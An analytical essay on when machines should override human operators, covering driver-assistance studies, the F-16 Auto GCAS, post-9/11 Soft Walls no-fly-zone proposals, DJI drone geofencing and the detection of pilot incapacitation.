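The collision counts are also weaker evidence for machine action than Inagaki and Sheridan's summary of the research suggests. They say that warnings were less effective in both cases when drivers disregarded them. That may be so, but the lane-change scenario produced three collisions with hard protection and one with warnings, a difference far too small to favour either. All the drivers first drove without support, so practice may also account for some of the later improvement.

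Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) then tested soft protection in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*. Itoh, in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, reports the collisions in four traffic arrangements, with ten trials of each. Over all 40 trials, drivers had 18 collisions without support, 4 with warnings and 2 with soft protection. Soft protection did better than warnings in only one arrangement, in which every unaided driver crashed, four crashed despite a warning, and none crashed with soft protection. In the other three, drivers had two collisions with soft protection and none with warnings.

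Itoh suggests that a driver who crashed with soft protection had misunderstood it. One vehicle was in the blind spot and another was farther back, visible in the mirror. The driver may have taken the stiff wheel as a warning about the visible vehicle, judged that there was room, and turned the wheel anyway. An override that lets a driver correct the machine's mistakes also lets the driver act on a wrong guess about what the machine has detected.

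### Whether drivers would come to rely on it

Regulators have worried that drivers will pay less attention if the car can rescue them. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, describes the principles of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, under which the driver had primary responsibility for safety and had to be able to override any assistance. Pre-crash braking already fit these principles poorly, because the car applied the brakes without the driver's command. Inagaki (2011) explains that manufacturers designed such brakes to reduce the damage from a collision instead of preventing it because the authorities were concerned about overreliance. Itoh (2008) reports that Japan still prohibited automatic braking intended to avoid the collision altogether.

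Inagaki (2011) doubts that people would rely on emergency braking in this way. Most drivers would rarely see it work, so they would have little reason to trust it. It also acts for only a few seconds. A driver who relied on it would gain nothing by doing something else in that time, and would risk their life because they could not step in quickly enough if it failed.

This argument covers only the seconds when the brakes are acting. A driver who trusted them might look at a phone for several minutes beforehand, which would be foolish but still a benefit to the driver.

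There is some evidence that drivers rely too much on warnings. Itoh reports that when alarms sounded earlier than drivers would normally have braked, some drivers began to wait for the alarm instead of judging the danger themselves. They braked significantly later when the alarm failed. When he and Inagaki timed the alarm to each driver's average braking point, drivers' braking habits hardly changed. When the car ahead braked hardest, at 0.65 g, distracted drivers had 10 collisions in 200 trials with no alarm, 3 with the individually timed alarm and none with the early one. The early alarm was the safest while it worked, but it also changed how people drove the most. Overreliance can therefore occur even when a system leaves every decision to the driver, so keeping the human out of the decision is not what causes it.

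### Saving an aircraft at the last moment

Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force equips its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed to prevent this. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied trust in the system, say that pilots in such crashes are either unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it in time, for instance because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high g.

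The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a system in which a monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If the monitor detects an imminent collision, a controller takes over from the pilot and flies the aircraft clear. To do this, a fighter always rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up, at about 5 g according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

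Auto GCAS avoids one of the hardest parts of Inagaki and Sheridan's model because it does not have to determine what the pilot is doing or why. An unconscious pilot fails to pull up, which is an omission, while a disoriented pilot may take the wrong action and steer towards the ground, believing it is the way out. The same recovery works for both. The system also does not have to detect incapacity, which is so rare that most alarms for it are false.

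It still has to avoid interrupting a fit pilot who is flying low or diving on purpose, and it does so mainly by waiting. Lockheed Martin describes the recovery as coming at the last instant. A rough calculation shows why an automatic system can wait so much longer than a warning can. Suppose that a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 490 knots, or about 830 feet per second. In a pull of n g, it follows an arc with a radius of roughly

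R = V² / ((n − 1)g)

which at 5 g is about 5,300 feet. Levelling out from the dive then takes R × (1 − cos 30°), or about 700 feet of height, ignoring the time needed to roll and to build up the pull. If a pilot takes two seconds to react to a warning, the aircraft drops another 830 feet first. The warning must therefore come at over 1,500 feet, where many pilots would still be diving quite deliberately. A pilot who meant to start the pull at 1,000 feet would get a false alarm from the warning system and no interference from the automatic one.

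### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The FAA VAIL Project ranks three requirements for Auto GCAS. The first, "do no harm", is that the system must not make the flight more dangerous. For example, it switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude from its sensors, because a recovery based on false readings might fly the aircraft into the ground. The second, "do not interfere", is that the system must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent. Avoiding the ground comes last, so the system does nothing unless it can establish that there is a danger and that its manoeuvre would help.

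The FAA VAIL Project explains that preventing nuisances comes first, even though the system's only purpose is to avoid the ground, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then protects nobody. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot who was in no danger. Suppose a sensitive system would prevent 97 per cent of crashes if it were always on, but its false alarms lead pilots to leave it on for only 60 per cent of their flying. It would prevent about 58 per cent of crashes. A less sensitive system that caught 90 per cent and stayed on for 95 per cent of flying would prevent about 86 per cent. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise places preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

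In practice, a nuisance activation of Auto GCAS is a recovery that starts when no collision was imminent. This definition leaves open how close to the ground counts as imminent, and pilots may disagree. The flight-test engineers developed their criteria using a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which flies an automatic recovery when the pilot asks for one. The point at which pilots ask for a recovery presumably indicates how late Auto GCAS must start one so that they don't find it unnecessary.

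### The record so far

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a 2010 project tested the system in more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the system's predictions, recoveries and height margins to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

Auto GCAS had saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s by May 2020, according to a Lockheed Martin statement reproduced by Defence Blog. It was then operating on more than 600 US Air Force F-16s. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was reportedly the fourth confirmed save, recorded on the aircraft's head-up display video. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee from an allied country who also survived after losing consciousness under high g. The system was still in service in March 2026, when airmen worked on its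 components at Holloman Air Force Base (Air Education and Training Command, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s had no accidents of this kind for more than eight years after the system was installed. This is stronger evidence than the count of saves, because deciding that a pilot would otherwise have crashed always involves some judgement. Both figures show the benefit of letting the machine take over, but not how often it did so needlessly.

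The results may not apply to other aircraft. A 5 g pull would break the "do no harm" rule in an airliner, which only has to withstand 2.5 g undamaged. By the formula above, a 2.5 g pull at the same speed needs an arc more than two and a half times as wide, so the recovery would have to start much earlier and would interrupt more pilots who were in no danger.

Light aircraft lack the power to climb steeply out of danger, but their lower speed lets them turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project is developing open-source versions of Auto GCAS that use this ability. Its design has at least three escape manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing turn to the left and a climbing turn to the right. The monitor therefore has to choose a manoeuvre as well as detect the danger. The system should also be able to wait longer, since it need not act while more than one manoeuvre would still work. The design is promising,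 but the F-16's record is not evidence that it works.

### What the pilot can override

According to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, pilots insisted on keeping final authority, so the team testing Auto GCAS on an experimental F-16 at first let them override it at any time. The team changed its mind after extensive flight tests and discussions with F-22 test pilots. Mark Skoog, who worked on the programme, recalled that even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum safe height. In some hard recoveries, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet.

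A system that acts at the last moment has no height to spare for this. In the 30-degree dive described above, delaying the pull by 0.3 seconds would use up about 120 feet. Pushing the wrong way would use up more, because the aircraft would also have to undo the effect of the push. An action lasting 0.3 seconds is also more like a flinch than a considered decision.

The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, up to the limit on the wing's angle to the airflow. The pilot could also cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. Lockheed Martin confirms that the operational system has a pilot override but does not describe it in this much detail, so these limits are firmly established only for the test aircraft.

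This arrangement is partly hard and partly soft. The pilot can strengthen the recovery or stop it, but cannot spoil it by steering slightly to one side. Accidental overrides are also less likely, because both ways of cancelling require a distinct action. Someone who believes the human should have the final say could accept this arrangement, because the pilot keeps a veto. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts preserving the pilot's ability to intervene as part of "do no harm", along with not injuring the pilot, damaging the aircraft or sending it out of control.

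The veto protects the pilot against a false recovery, such as one based on a wrong map. But the system cannot check whether the pilot is right to use it. A disoriented pilot who is convinced that the aircraft is climbing may deliberately press the paddle and stop the recovery.

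## The view that some takeovers must not be reversible by the person at the controls

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some engineers argued that an aircraft should sometimes ignore the commands of whoever is flying it and give that person no means of overriding it. The men who seized the four airliners did not want to survive, unlike a pilot who wrongly cancels an Auto GCAS recovery.

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of them. Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* quotes his white paper, in which he says that the surest policy is "to prohibit override in any form". A flight computer registers that somebody has pressed a switch or pushed a control, but not who did it or why. If a captain can cancel a takeover with a button, so can a hijacker in the captain's seat. A secret code would add little protection, because an armed hijacker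 could force the captain to enter it.

A former Navy pilot suggested a compromise in *Airlines Need Fail-Safe Programs* (Los Angeles Times, 1999). His aircraft could carry a nuclear weapon, which he could release only if a second qualified crew member moved a switch at the same time. He proposed similar limits for airliners, which the two pilots could exceed only by acting together. This would stop one rogue pilot, but not hijackers who took both pilots' seats or a hijacker who could frighten both pilots into obeying.

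Lee also considered letting somebody on the ground override the system. He thought this might be possible, but the radio link would need protection, and the person who authorised the override would become a new weak point.

### How Soft Walls would work

Lee called his proposal Soft Walls. The aircraft would carry a stored map of no-fly zones, such as the airspace over lower Manhattan or a nuclear power plant. Its computers would compare the map with the aircraft's position, using GPS and onboard gyroscopes. Far from any zone, the system would do nothing.

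Near a zone, the computers would start steering the aircraft away. In *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism* (Richard, 2003), Lee says the pilot would feel something like an external force. The pilot could steer against it, but it would keep growing until the aircraft would go no closer, so the wall is a hard limit at the boundary despite its name. The pilot could still turn in any direction that led away from the zone.

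Lee wanted pilots to keep as much authority as possible while the system kept the aircraft out of the zone. He also wanted the whole system on board, so that nobody could attack it through a radio link. According to Flight International, fly-by-wire aircraft would need only new software. Most airliners of the time had mechanical controls. Lee's team hoped to make the system work through the autopilot on those aircraft, but nobody knew how long that would take or what it would cost.

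The push has to start well outside the zone because airliners turn slowly. At speed V and bank angle φ, an aircraft flies a circle of radius

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft heading straight for a wall must start its turn at least R away from it. At a bank of 25 degrees, R is about 0.7 miles at 140 knots, a typical landing speed, 2.3 miles at 250 knots and more than 8 miles at 480 knots. The runways of Washington's Reagan National Airport are less than two miles from the Pentagon. A wall that pushed at a fixed distance would therefore either block ordinary landings or act too late against a fast aircraft, so the push has to depend on speed and heading as well as distance.

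### Refusing one outcome and removing all control

Other proposals went further and would have taken control of the whole flight away from the cockpit. In a speech on 27 September 2001, President Bush promised to look into technology that would let air traffic controllers land a distressed aircraft by remote control. Richard describes a "panic button" that would make an on-board computer land the aircraft at the nearest airfield.

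Boeing, whose research arm was working with Berkeley on Soft Walls, also sought a patent on an autopilot that nobody on board could switch off. *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle* (Brown, 2004) describes a system that engages when the security of the cockpit controls is in doubt. It could engage by itself, or a person could engage it from inside the aircraft or by radio. It would then disconnect the cockpit controls, draw its power by a route that people on board could not interrupt, or both. Boeing received the US patent in 2006.

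| Proposal | What starts it | What the person at the controls can still do | Needs a radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Walls | The aircraft nears a stored zone | Fly anywhere outside the zones | No |
| Panic button | A pilot presses it | Presumably nothing until the aircraft lands | No |
| Remote landing | Somebody on the ground takes over | Nothing | Yes |
| Boeing's patent | The system itself, a person on board or a person on the ground | Nothing | Only if a person on the ground starts it |

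Soft Walls only prevents aircraft from entering a zone, while the other designs remove all control from the cockpit. Removing control requires the machine or someone else to judge whether the people in the cockpit should still have it. Hijackings are so rare that, even with a very accurate detector, most of the crews locked out would be innocent.

Soft Walls avoids this problem because it applies the same limits to a captain and a hijacker. It relies on the aircraft's position and direction, so it does not have to determine who is flying or why. An honest crew loses little, since it rarely has reason to enter a zone.

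However, Soft Walls protects people inside the zones and hardly anybody else. A hijacker could still crash the aircraft just outside a zone, or into an unprotected mountainside, as the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 did in 2015. To save the passengers, somebody or something other than the hijacker has to land the aircraft.

### Emergencies that lead into a zone

The most obvious objection is that a crew might need to enter a forbidden zone to save the aircraft. Lee answered in Salon that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, and that losing the aircraft and everyone aboard would be better.

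This argument is convincing for Fifth Avenue. If the N people on board have a chance q of surviving a landing inside the zone and would certainly die otherwise, the landing saves qN lives on average. On a crowded street, it could easily kill more people than that. But zones also contain rivers, parks and empty roads. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after leaving LaGuardia Airport. Its captain landed it on the Hudson River beside midtown Manhattan, and all 155 people on board survived. A wall around Manhattan that included the river might have turned the aircraft away when it had no height to spare.

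Designers could make the zones smaller, but that would leave less room to stop a fast aircraft. They would also have to decide which neighbourhoods to protect. Salon imagined towns lobbying for zones of their own, so that emergency landings would happen in places with less influence. Lee accepted that where to put the zones is partly a political, military and ethical question.

He also raised a problem that better maps would not solve. To steer away from a zone, the software might increase thrust from a burning engine, sending it more fuel when any pilot would cut the supply. Preventing one outcome can thus require the system to operate other controls, so it needs data on the aircraft's condition as well as its position.

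### False positions

Soft Walls also depends on knowing where the aircraft is. Lee acknowledged that a passenger with the right radio equipment could make GPS useless. The gyroscopes would then be a backup, and he said the problem was to provide enough layers of backup that jamming would not cause the software to disable the aircraft.

Backups help, but the designer must still decide what the system does when it is unsure of its position. If it switches itself off, a jammer can be used as the off switch that Lee wanted to exclude. If it stays on, it may act on a wrong position. An airliner's inertial navigation typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so an hour of jamming could move the wall by more than the width of many of the places it protects.

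Deceiving the GPS receiver would be worse than jamming it. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Automagic No-Fly-Zone Enforcement* (2004) suggested that an attacker could broadcast false GPS signals to move the apparent boundary of the no-fly zone and steer an aircraft towards a target. The computers could detect a sudden jump by comparing GPS with the gyroscopes, but a slow deception would be harder to distinguish from ordinary drift. With no override, the pilots could recognise their true location from the window but be unable to correct the aircraft's course.

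### Faulty software and the pilots' objections

Duane Woerth, then president of the Air Line Pilots Association, objected that designers must assume any component will fail at the worst possible time, so crews need procedures for overcoming each failure. He compared Soft Walls to HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Lee replied that HAL behaved more like a human than a computer, that humans are not very reliable, and that computers had made cars safer.

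Lee's reply addresses how often machines fail, but Woerth was also asking what a crew can do when one does. A system without an override gives the crew no remedy, so it has to be reliable enough not to need one. Suppose, for illustration, that the walls would prevent one attack as deadly as those of 11 September, which killed nearly 3,000 people, every 20 years, saving about 150 lives a year. Ed Badolato, a security consultant, told Salon that the United States had 35,000 flights a day. If each fatal fault killed 150 people, one such fault a year, or one in nearly 13 million flights, would cancel the benefit.

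Aviation regulators already expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Software that met this standard would pass the test easily, and Lee expected certification to be the main expense. But the standard concerns equipment that fails, and is of little use in judging equipment that works as designed and keeps a crippled aircraft away from the only place it could land. The benefit may also be smaller than in the illustration, because reinforced cockpit doors make some of the same attacks harder.

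Supporters of Soft Walls pointed out that fly-by-wire aircraft already refused some commands. An airline pilot who spoke to Salon under the name P. Smith could accept protection against stalls, but not an aircraft that "takes navigation into its own hands". Stall protection nearly always serves the pilot's own purpose, since hardly any pilot wants to stall an airliner. But a no-fly zone protects people on the ground, possibly at the expense of the people on board, for whom the pilot is responsible.

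Boeing's researchers expected flight crews to prefer the walls to being shot down or having someone on the ground take over, but they acknowledged that they still had to find out what pilots thought.

### What engineers built and flew

Soft Walls never entered airline service. *Soft Walls Implemented Through the Ptolemy II/Flight Simulator* (Ahmadi, 2003) reported a version that ran in a simulator. Boeing asked the US Department of Defense for money to test the method in better simulators and eventually in aircraft. The closest thing to a flight at the time was a Honeywell prototype that reportedly kept a Beechcraft from hitting a mountain, but the account comes from an anonymous Slashdot post about an ABC News report. Boeing's patent did not lead to any known installation either, although conspiracy theorists have claimed that some airliners secretly carry the system.

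Two decades later, a similar kind of wall did fly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of an automatic escape manoeuvre:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_escape

The weight λ runs from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the machine does. To set it, the computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level turn away from the boundary at once. The smallest margin along that predicted path is h, and

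λ = e^(−βh)

as long as h is not negative. The constant β determines how late the machine steps in. Suppose that h is in seconds and β is 0.2. With 20 seconds in hand, the machine's share is about 2 per cent. It rises to 14 per cent at 10 seconds, 55 per cent at 3 seconds and 100 per cent when no margin is left.

The team told the pilots to try to exceed the limits. In one test the pilot flew straight at an invisible fence, and the machine gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the aircraft stayed parallel. Another pilot tried several times in ten minutes to violate the fence, the minimum altitude and the load limits together. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the fence and above the minimum altitude, and the load exceeded its limit only slightly. Singletary and colleagues count all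 14 test scenarios as successes.

These flights show that a wall can yield control gradually and hand it back as soon as the pilot turns away. They also show that, at the boundary, preventing an outcome is much the same as removing the pilot's control. While the pilot was rolling towards the fence, λ was close to 1, so the machine was doing almost all the steering.

Leaving the pilot a larger share of control allowed the aircraft to bob up and down as λ rose and fell when one pilot kept pushing down against the minimum altitude. The team decided against a steeper rise in λ, which would have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot.

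The tests did not cover Lee's most contentious rule, because the pilot could disengage Guardrails and did so to end one test. Guardrails also did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. It could not have stopped a hostile pilot from closing the throttles. The mathematical proof that the aircraft stays inside its limits applies to a simplified model that leaves out wind. The system's developers reported the results themselves, and Singletary runs a company that is turning such methods into products. Still, Guardrails resisted determined pilots' inputs in a real aircraft, which Soft Walls had done only in simulation.

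### No-fly zones on consumer drones

Drones should be an easier case because they carry no passengers whom a refusal could kill. DJI, the Chinese company that is the largest maker of civilian drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013, according to Leswing (2015). No law required them, and Newsshooter describes the system as a voluntary feature to keep operators from straying into restricted airspace around places such as airports and prisons.

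Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* (2021) explains that operators with a verified account could unlock some of DJI's no-fly zones themselves but needed special permission from DJI for others.

DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries in January 2024, and did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. The US zones, which had covered airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, became "enhanced warning zones" based on data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the app still displays a warning but no longer stops the flight.

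DJI called this "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* explains that the change fits the regulatory principle that the operator has final responsibility. There is a good argument for the change, because the FAA decides who may fly in restricted airspace, yet under the old system an operator with FAA authorisation could still need permission from DJI, which had no legal say.

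Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, criticised the decision in posts quoted by The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing*. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that the zones had made aviation safer, particularly by protecting pilots who did not know the rules, and cited a DJI drone that crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. DJI answered that the earlier change in Europe had produced "no evidence of increased risk". The European change was only a year old, and the mandatory zones around British airports had remained in force, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

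DJI's old zones were for people who strayed by mistake, and neither the system nor Schulman's defence of it relies on Lee's argument. A warning can stop such people if they read it and care, but somebody who means harm will ignore it. That person could also avoid DJI's software by flying another maker's drone, whereas a hijacker has to use the aircraft he has seized. The case for a block with no override is therefore weaker for drones than for airliners, even though wrongly blocking a drone does much less harm.

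Critics also cited the collision of an unauthorised DJI drone with an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) gave it as a reason to doubt that all drone pilots would follow the rules. The collision supports that doubt, but it is poor evidence for the old no-fly zones because it happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed them.

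## Whether a machine can recognise an incapacitated operator

Auto GCAS pulls a fighter away from the ground whether its pilot is unconscious or only distracted, and Soft Walls would have turned an aircraft back whether a captain or a hijacker was flying it. Other takeovers make sense only if something is wrong with the operator. If an airliner cruised with one pilot awake, for example, its equipment would have to detect that this pilot had collapsed and then wake the other one.

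Manufacturers have proposed such flights, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether they could be safe. As part of that research, *D-5 Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen et al., 2024) reviewed what is known about detecting incapacitation. It starts from the definition used by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency: any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety.

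### Total or partial, obvious or subtle

Rutten and colleagues classify incapacitation along two axes. The first runs from total to partial. A pilot having an epileptic seizure cannot perform any task, while one with food poisoning may manage the radio but not a landing. The second runs from obvious to subtle, according to how easily other people can tell. A seizure is obvious, but a pilot who has fallen asleep behind sunglasses is just as unable to fly and looks much the same as before. Incapacitation can also come on gradually, and the pilot may then recognise the symptoms and declare it.

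ICAO describes subtle incapacitation as a mild loss of alertness or a mental preoccupation, with slower reactions and poorer judgement. Fatigue, mild depression, family worries or hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen) can cause it. The most difficult cases are those ICAO calls cognitive, in which a pilot is "mentally disoriented, mentally incapacitated or obstinate, while physically able and vocally responsive".

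Subtle incapacitation is the hardest kind for a machine to recognise. The pilot keeps talking and working the controls, so a system that detects silence or stillness will miss it. Asking the pilot may not help, since the pilot may be unaware of the problem or deny it. Fit pilots are also sometimes slow or preoccupied, so measurements for fit and unfit pilots overlap heavily and no threshold separates them well.

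According to Rutten and colleagues, medical examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots who fear losing their licences hide them. Pilots would have the same reason to hide symptoms from a cockpit monitor if its recordings could reach an examiner.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

Medical incapacitation in flight occurs up to 0.45 times per million flight hours, according to a 2004 study of US airline pilots that Rutten and colleagues cite. (The conclusion of their paper gives the figure per 10 million hours, apparently by mistake.) Between 50 and 70 per cent of cases are stomach upsets, headaches and blocked ears or sinuses, which seldom incapacitate a pilot completely. Nobody systematically records partial incapacitation, so there is no reliable rate for it.

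Rutten and colleagues give estimates by age for sudden and total incapacitation. The lower estimate is based on the general population's death rate from cardiovascular disease, and the upper estimate on its hospital admission rate for the same disease. A further factor allows for pilots being healthier than average.

| Age | Lower estimate, cases per billion flight hours | Upper estimate, cases per billion flight hours |
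|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 1.14 | 59.4 |
| 45–54 | 11.4 | 522 |
| 55–64 | 60.5 | 1,040 |
| 65–74 | 160 | 1,630 |

The risk rises steeply in middle age, but its size is very uncertain. For pilots aged 45 to 54, the upper estimate is about 46 times the lower one. Many people admitted to hospital with heart disease never collapse without warning, so the upper estimate is probably too high for heart disease. But neither estimate includes seizures or acute psychosis.

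Pilots report far more incapacitation than this. Rutten and colleagues distributed an online survey through European airlines and pilot unions in late 2023 and analysed 6,300 responses. On average, respondents reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague once every 435 flight hours. They reported taking control because of it once every 1,667 hours, and because of total incapacitation once every 10,000 hours. This last rate is more than 200 times the rate in the 2004 study.

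Much of the gap probably comes from what the respondents counted as incapacitation. Of the 4,161 who described a type of incapacitation clearly enough to classify, 39 per cent mentioned fatigue, which ICAO's definition does not cover, and many of those had seen a colleague fall asleep. Stomach upsets came next, at 28 per cent. The questionnaire did not define subtle incapacitation, so answers about it probably include every kind of partial incapacitation.

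A few extreme answers also raise the averages. One respondent's figures implied taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 30 hours. Among 6,300 responses, that answer alone would account for about 5 per cent of the average. People with incidents to report may also be overrepresented, because respondents chose to take part, some had heard of the survey through unions, and another 4,646 people started it without finishing. The survey is good evidence that crews often deal with tired or unwell colleagues, but not a reliable measure of how often.

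### Timers and pedals

The simplest detectors time how long the operator has done nothing. Boeing's crew alertness monitor registers when a pilot uses certain switches, including those on the autopilot panel and the radio. If the pilots use none of them for too long, the message "PILOT RESPONSE" appears on the crew's alerting display. The monitor does not give this message below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps out.

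In the early 2000s, engineers developed a similar monitor for Airbus. They assumed that a drowsy pilot uses the aircraft's systems less. The monitor gave a visual alert after a period without activity and sounded an alarm a minute later. A trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights showed that the pilots' inputs were not enough to identify fatigue reliably. Rutten and colleagues report that the monitor might also need to measure something such as eye movements.

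Inactivity is weak evidence of incapacitation when an airliner is cruising, because a fit pilot may have nothing to do but watch. It is better evidence on a road, where a driver makes small steering corrections all the time. Some expensive cars take control and come to a safe stop if the driver has not touched the wheel or pedals for a set time. A timer therefore works best when the job keeps a fit operator busy, but designers most want to leave one pilot alone during cruise, when there is little to do.

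A driver has to hold a dead man's pedal in position, and the train brakes if the pedal moves out of it. This arrangement failed on 31 January 2003 on a passenger train south of Sydney, in New South Wales (NSW), Australia. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the driver had very probably become incapacitated shortly after leaving Waterfall station. The train continued to accelerate at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing him and six of the 47 passengers.

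The pedal did not trigger the brakes because the weight of the driver's legs held it in position after he collapsed. It could detect only pressure, so it could not distinguish a conscious driver from an unconscious one whose legs were still pressing on it. The train's guard, who was supposed to be the other safeguard against an incapacitated driver, did not intervene either.

An American-style alerter would have been harder to satisfy by accident, because it requires a new movement every so often, which a motionless leg does not supply. But drivers who reset a device hundreds of times a day can come to do it automatically. Rutten and colleagues report that this is a known weakness of such devices on trains, and that operating them can cause strain injuries. They suggest that an airliner might use one that needs resetting less often. That would reduce the strain and perhaps the habit, but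 a collapse could then go undetected for longer.

### Heart, eyes and brain

A machine could take measurements from the pilot's body instead of waiting for the pilot to do something. The table lists the main methods that Rutten and colleagues reviewed.

| Method | What it could reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on the chest | A stopped or irregular heart | Moving in the seat or even talking disturbs the signal, and they are intrusive to wear |
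| Wristband | The same, less accurately | It has to be neither too tight nor too loose, and arm movements affect it |
| Camera measuring heart rate from the face | The same, without contact | The pilot has to face the camera in suitable light |
| Eye tracker | Closed eyes, staring, changes in the pupils | Sunglasses, changing light and droopy eyelids interfere with it |
| Electrodes on the head (EEG) | Sleep, loss of concentration | Electromagnetic fields interfere, and fuller versions need gel and dozens of electrodes |
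| Infrared light through the skull (fNIRS) | Activity in parts of the brain | Blood oxygen responds slowly, and calibration is long and complex |

A stopped heart is one of the clearest signs of incapacitation, but a loose electrode produces much the same signal. Doctors sometimes use the term "smartwatch monsters" for movement or interference that a watch displays as a heart problem. Smaller changes are ambiguous even when the reading is accurate. A pilot's heart may race because of an illness or a thunderstorm ahead, and the machine needs a recording of that pilot at rest for comparison.

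Brain monitoring seems more direct, but hospital equipment was built for other purposes. One device uses electrodes on the forehead to estimate the depth of anaesthesia, so that patients do not wake during surgery. Its algorithm isn't designed to detect loss of consciousness, and adapting it would take considerable time and testing. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) also conclude that no available algorithm can reliably detect incapacitation in flight from such measurements.

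Designers also have to balance sensitivity and speed against false alarms. According to Rutten and colleagues, an algorithm strict enough to avoid false alarms can reliably detect that a pilot is asleep or dead only after several minutes. They recommend combining measurements, because no single one covers every kind of incapacitation, but the same trade-off remains. If the system gives an alarm only when two sensors agree, false alarms become rarer and missed cases more common. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the reverse happens.

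Pilots may refuse to wear this equipment, and Rutten and colleagues warn that European data protection rules and national laws on medical confidentiality may prevent airlines from monitoring vital signs at all.

### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Even an extremely good detector would mostly be wrong about sudden, total incapacitation, because the condition is so rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector never missed a case and gave only one false alarm per 10,000 flight hours. No detector that Rutten and colleagues describe is known to be this good. At their upper estimate for pilots aged 45 to 54, there are 5.22 cases in 10 million hours. If r is the rate of real cases and f the rate of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is right is

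r / (r + f) = 0.000000522 / (0.000000522 + 0.0001) ≈ 1/193

In 10 million hours the detector would give about 5 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. At the lower estimate for the same age group, only about one alarm in 8,800 would be true. For half its alarms to be true, even at the upper estimate, the detector could give no more than one false alarm in 1.9 million hours.

Yet such a detector would hardly be a nuisance. The pilots in the survey had flown 9,306 hours on average, so a typical respondent would have experienced about one false alarm in that time. If the alarm only woke a colleague, catching every collapse would justify the disturbance. If it locked the pilot out of the controls, 192 out of every 193 pilots it locked out would be fit to fly. The calculation is therefore an argument against hard protection based on a sensor alone, but a much weaker one against a takeover that a fit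 pilot can cancel.

The system can avoid most needless takeovers by asking the pilot to respond first. If 99 per cent of fit pilots answered the prompt in time, the 1,000 false alarms would become 10 needless takeovers, and about one takeover in three would be justified. If 99.9 per cent answered, about five in six would be justified. The prompt would not cause the system to miss unconscious pilots, because they cannot answer it.

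Subtle incapacitation appears to be common enough that rarity is not the main obstacle, but it is hard to detect. If pilots have to take over from a subtly incapacitated colleague once every 1,667 hours, as the survey suggests, there are about 6,000 such cases in 10 million hours. A detector that caught a fifth of them would give 1,200 true alarms against 1,000 false ones. However, it is difficult to find any sign that would catch even that many. Prompting the pilot to respond does not help much, because a drowsy or hypoxic pilot may still be able to press a button.

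### What a second pilot notices

Airliners currently rely on the other pilot to detect incapacitation. Airlines train crews to watch each other and to apply the two-communication rule. Under this rule, a pilot should strongly suspect subtle incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two remarks, or to one remark while the aircraft is departing significantly from its normal flight profile. The remarks work like a prompt that an operator answers by pressing a button, but the reply has to make sense, which is harder for a confused pilot.

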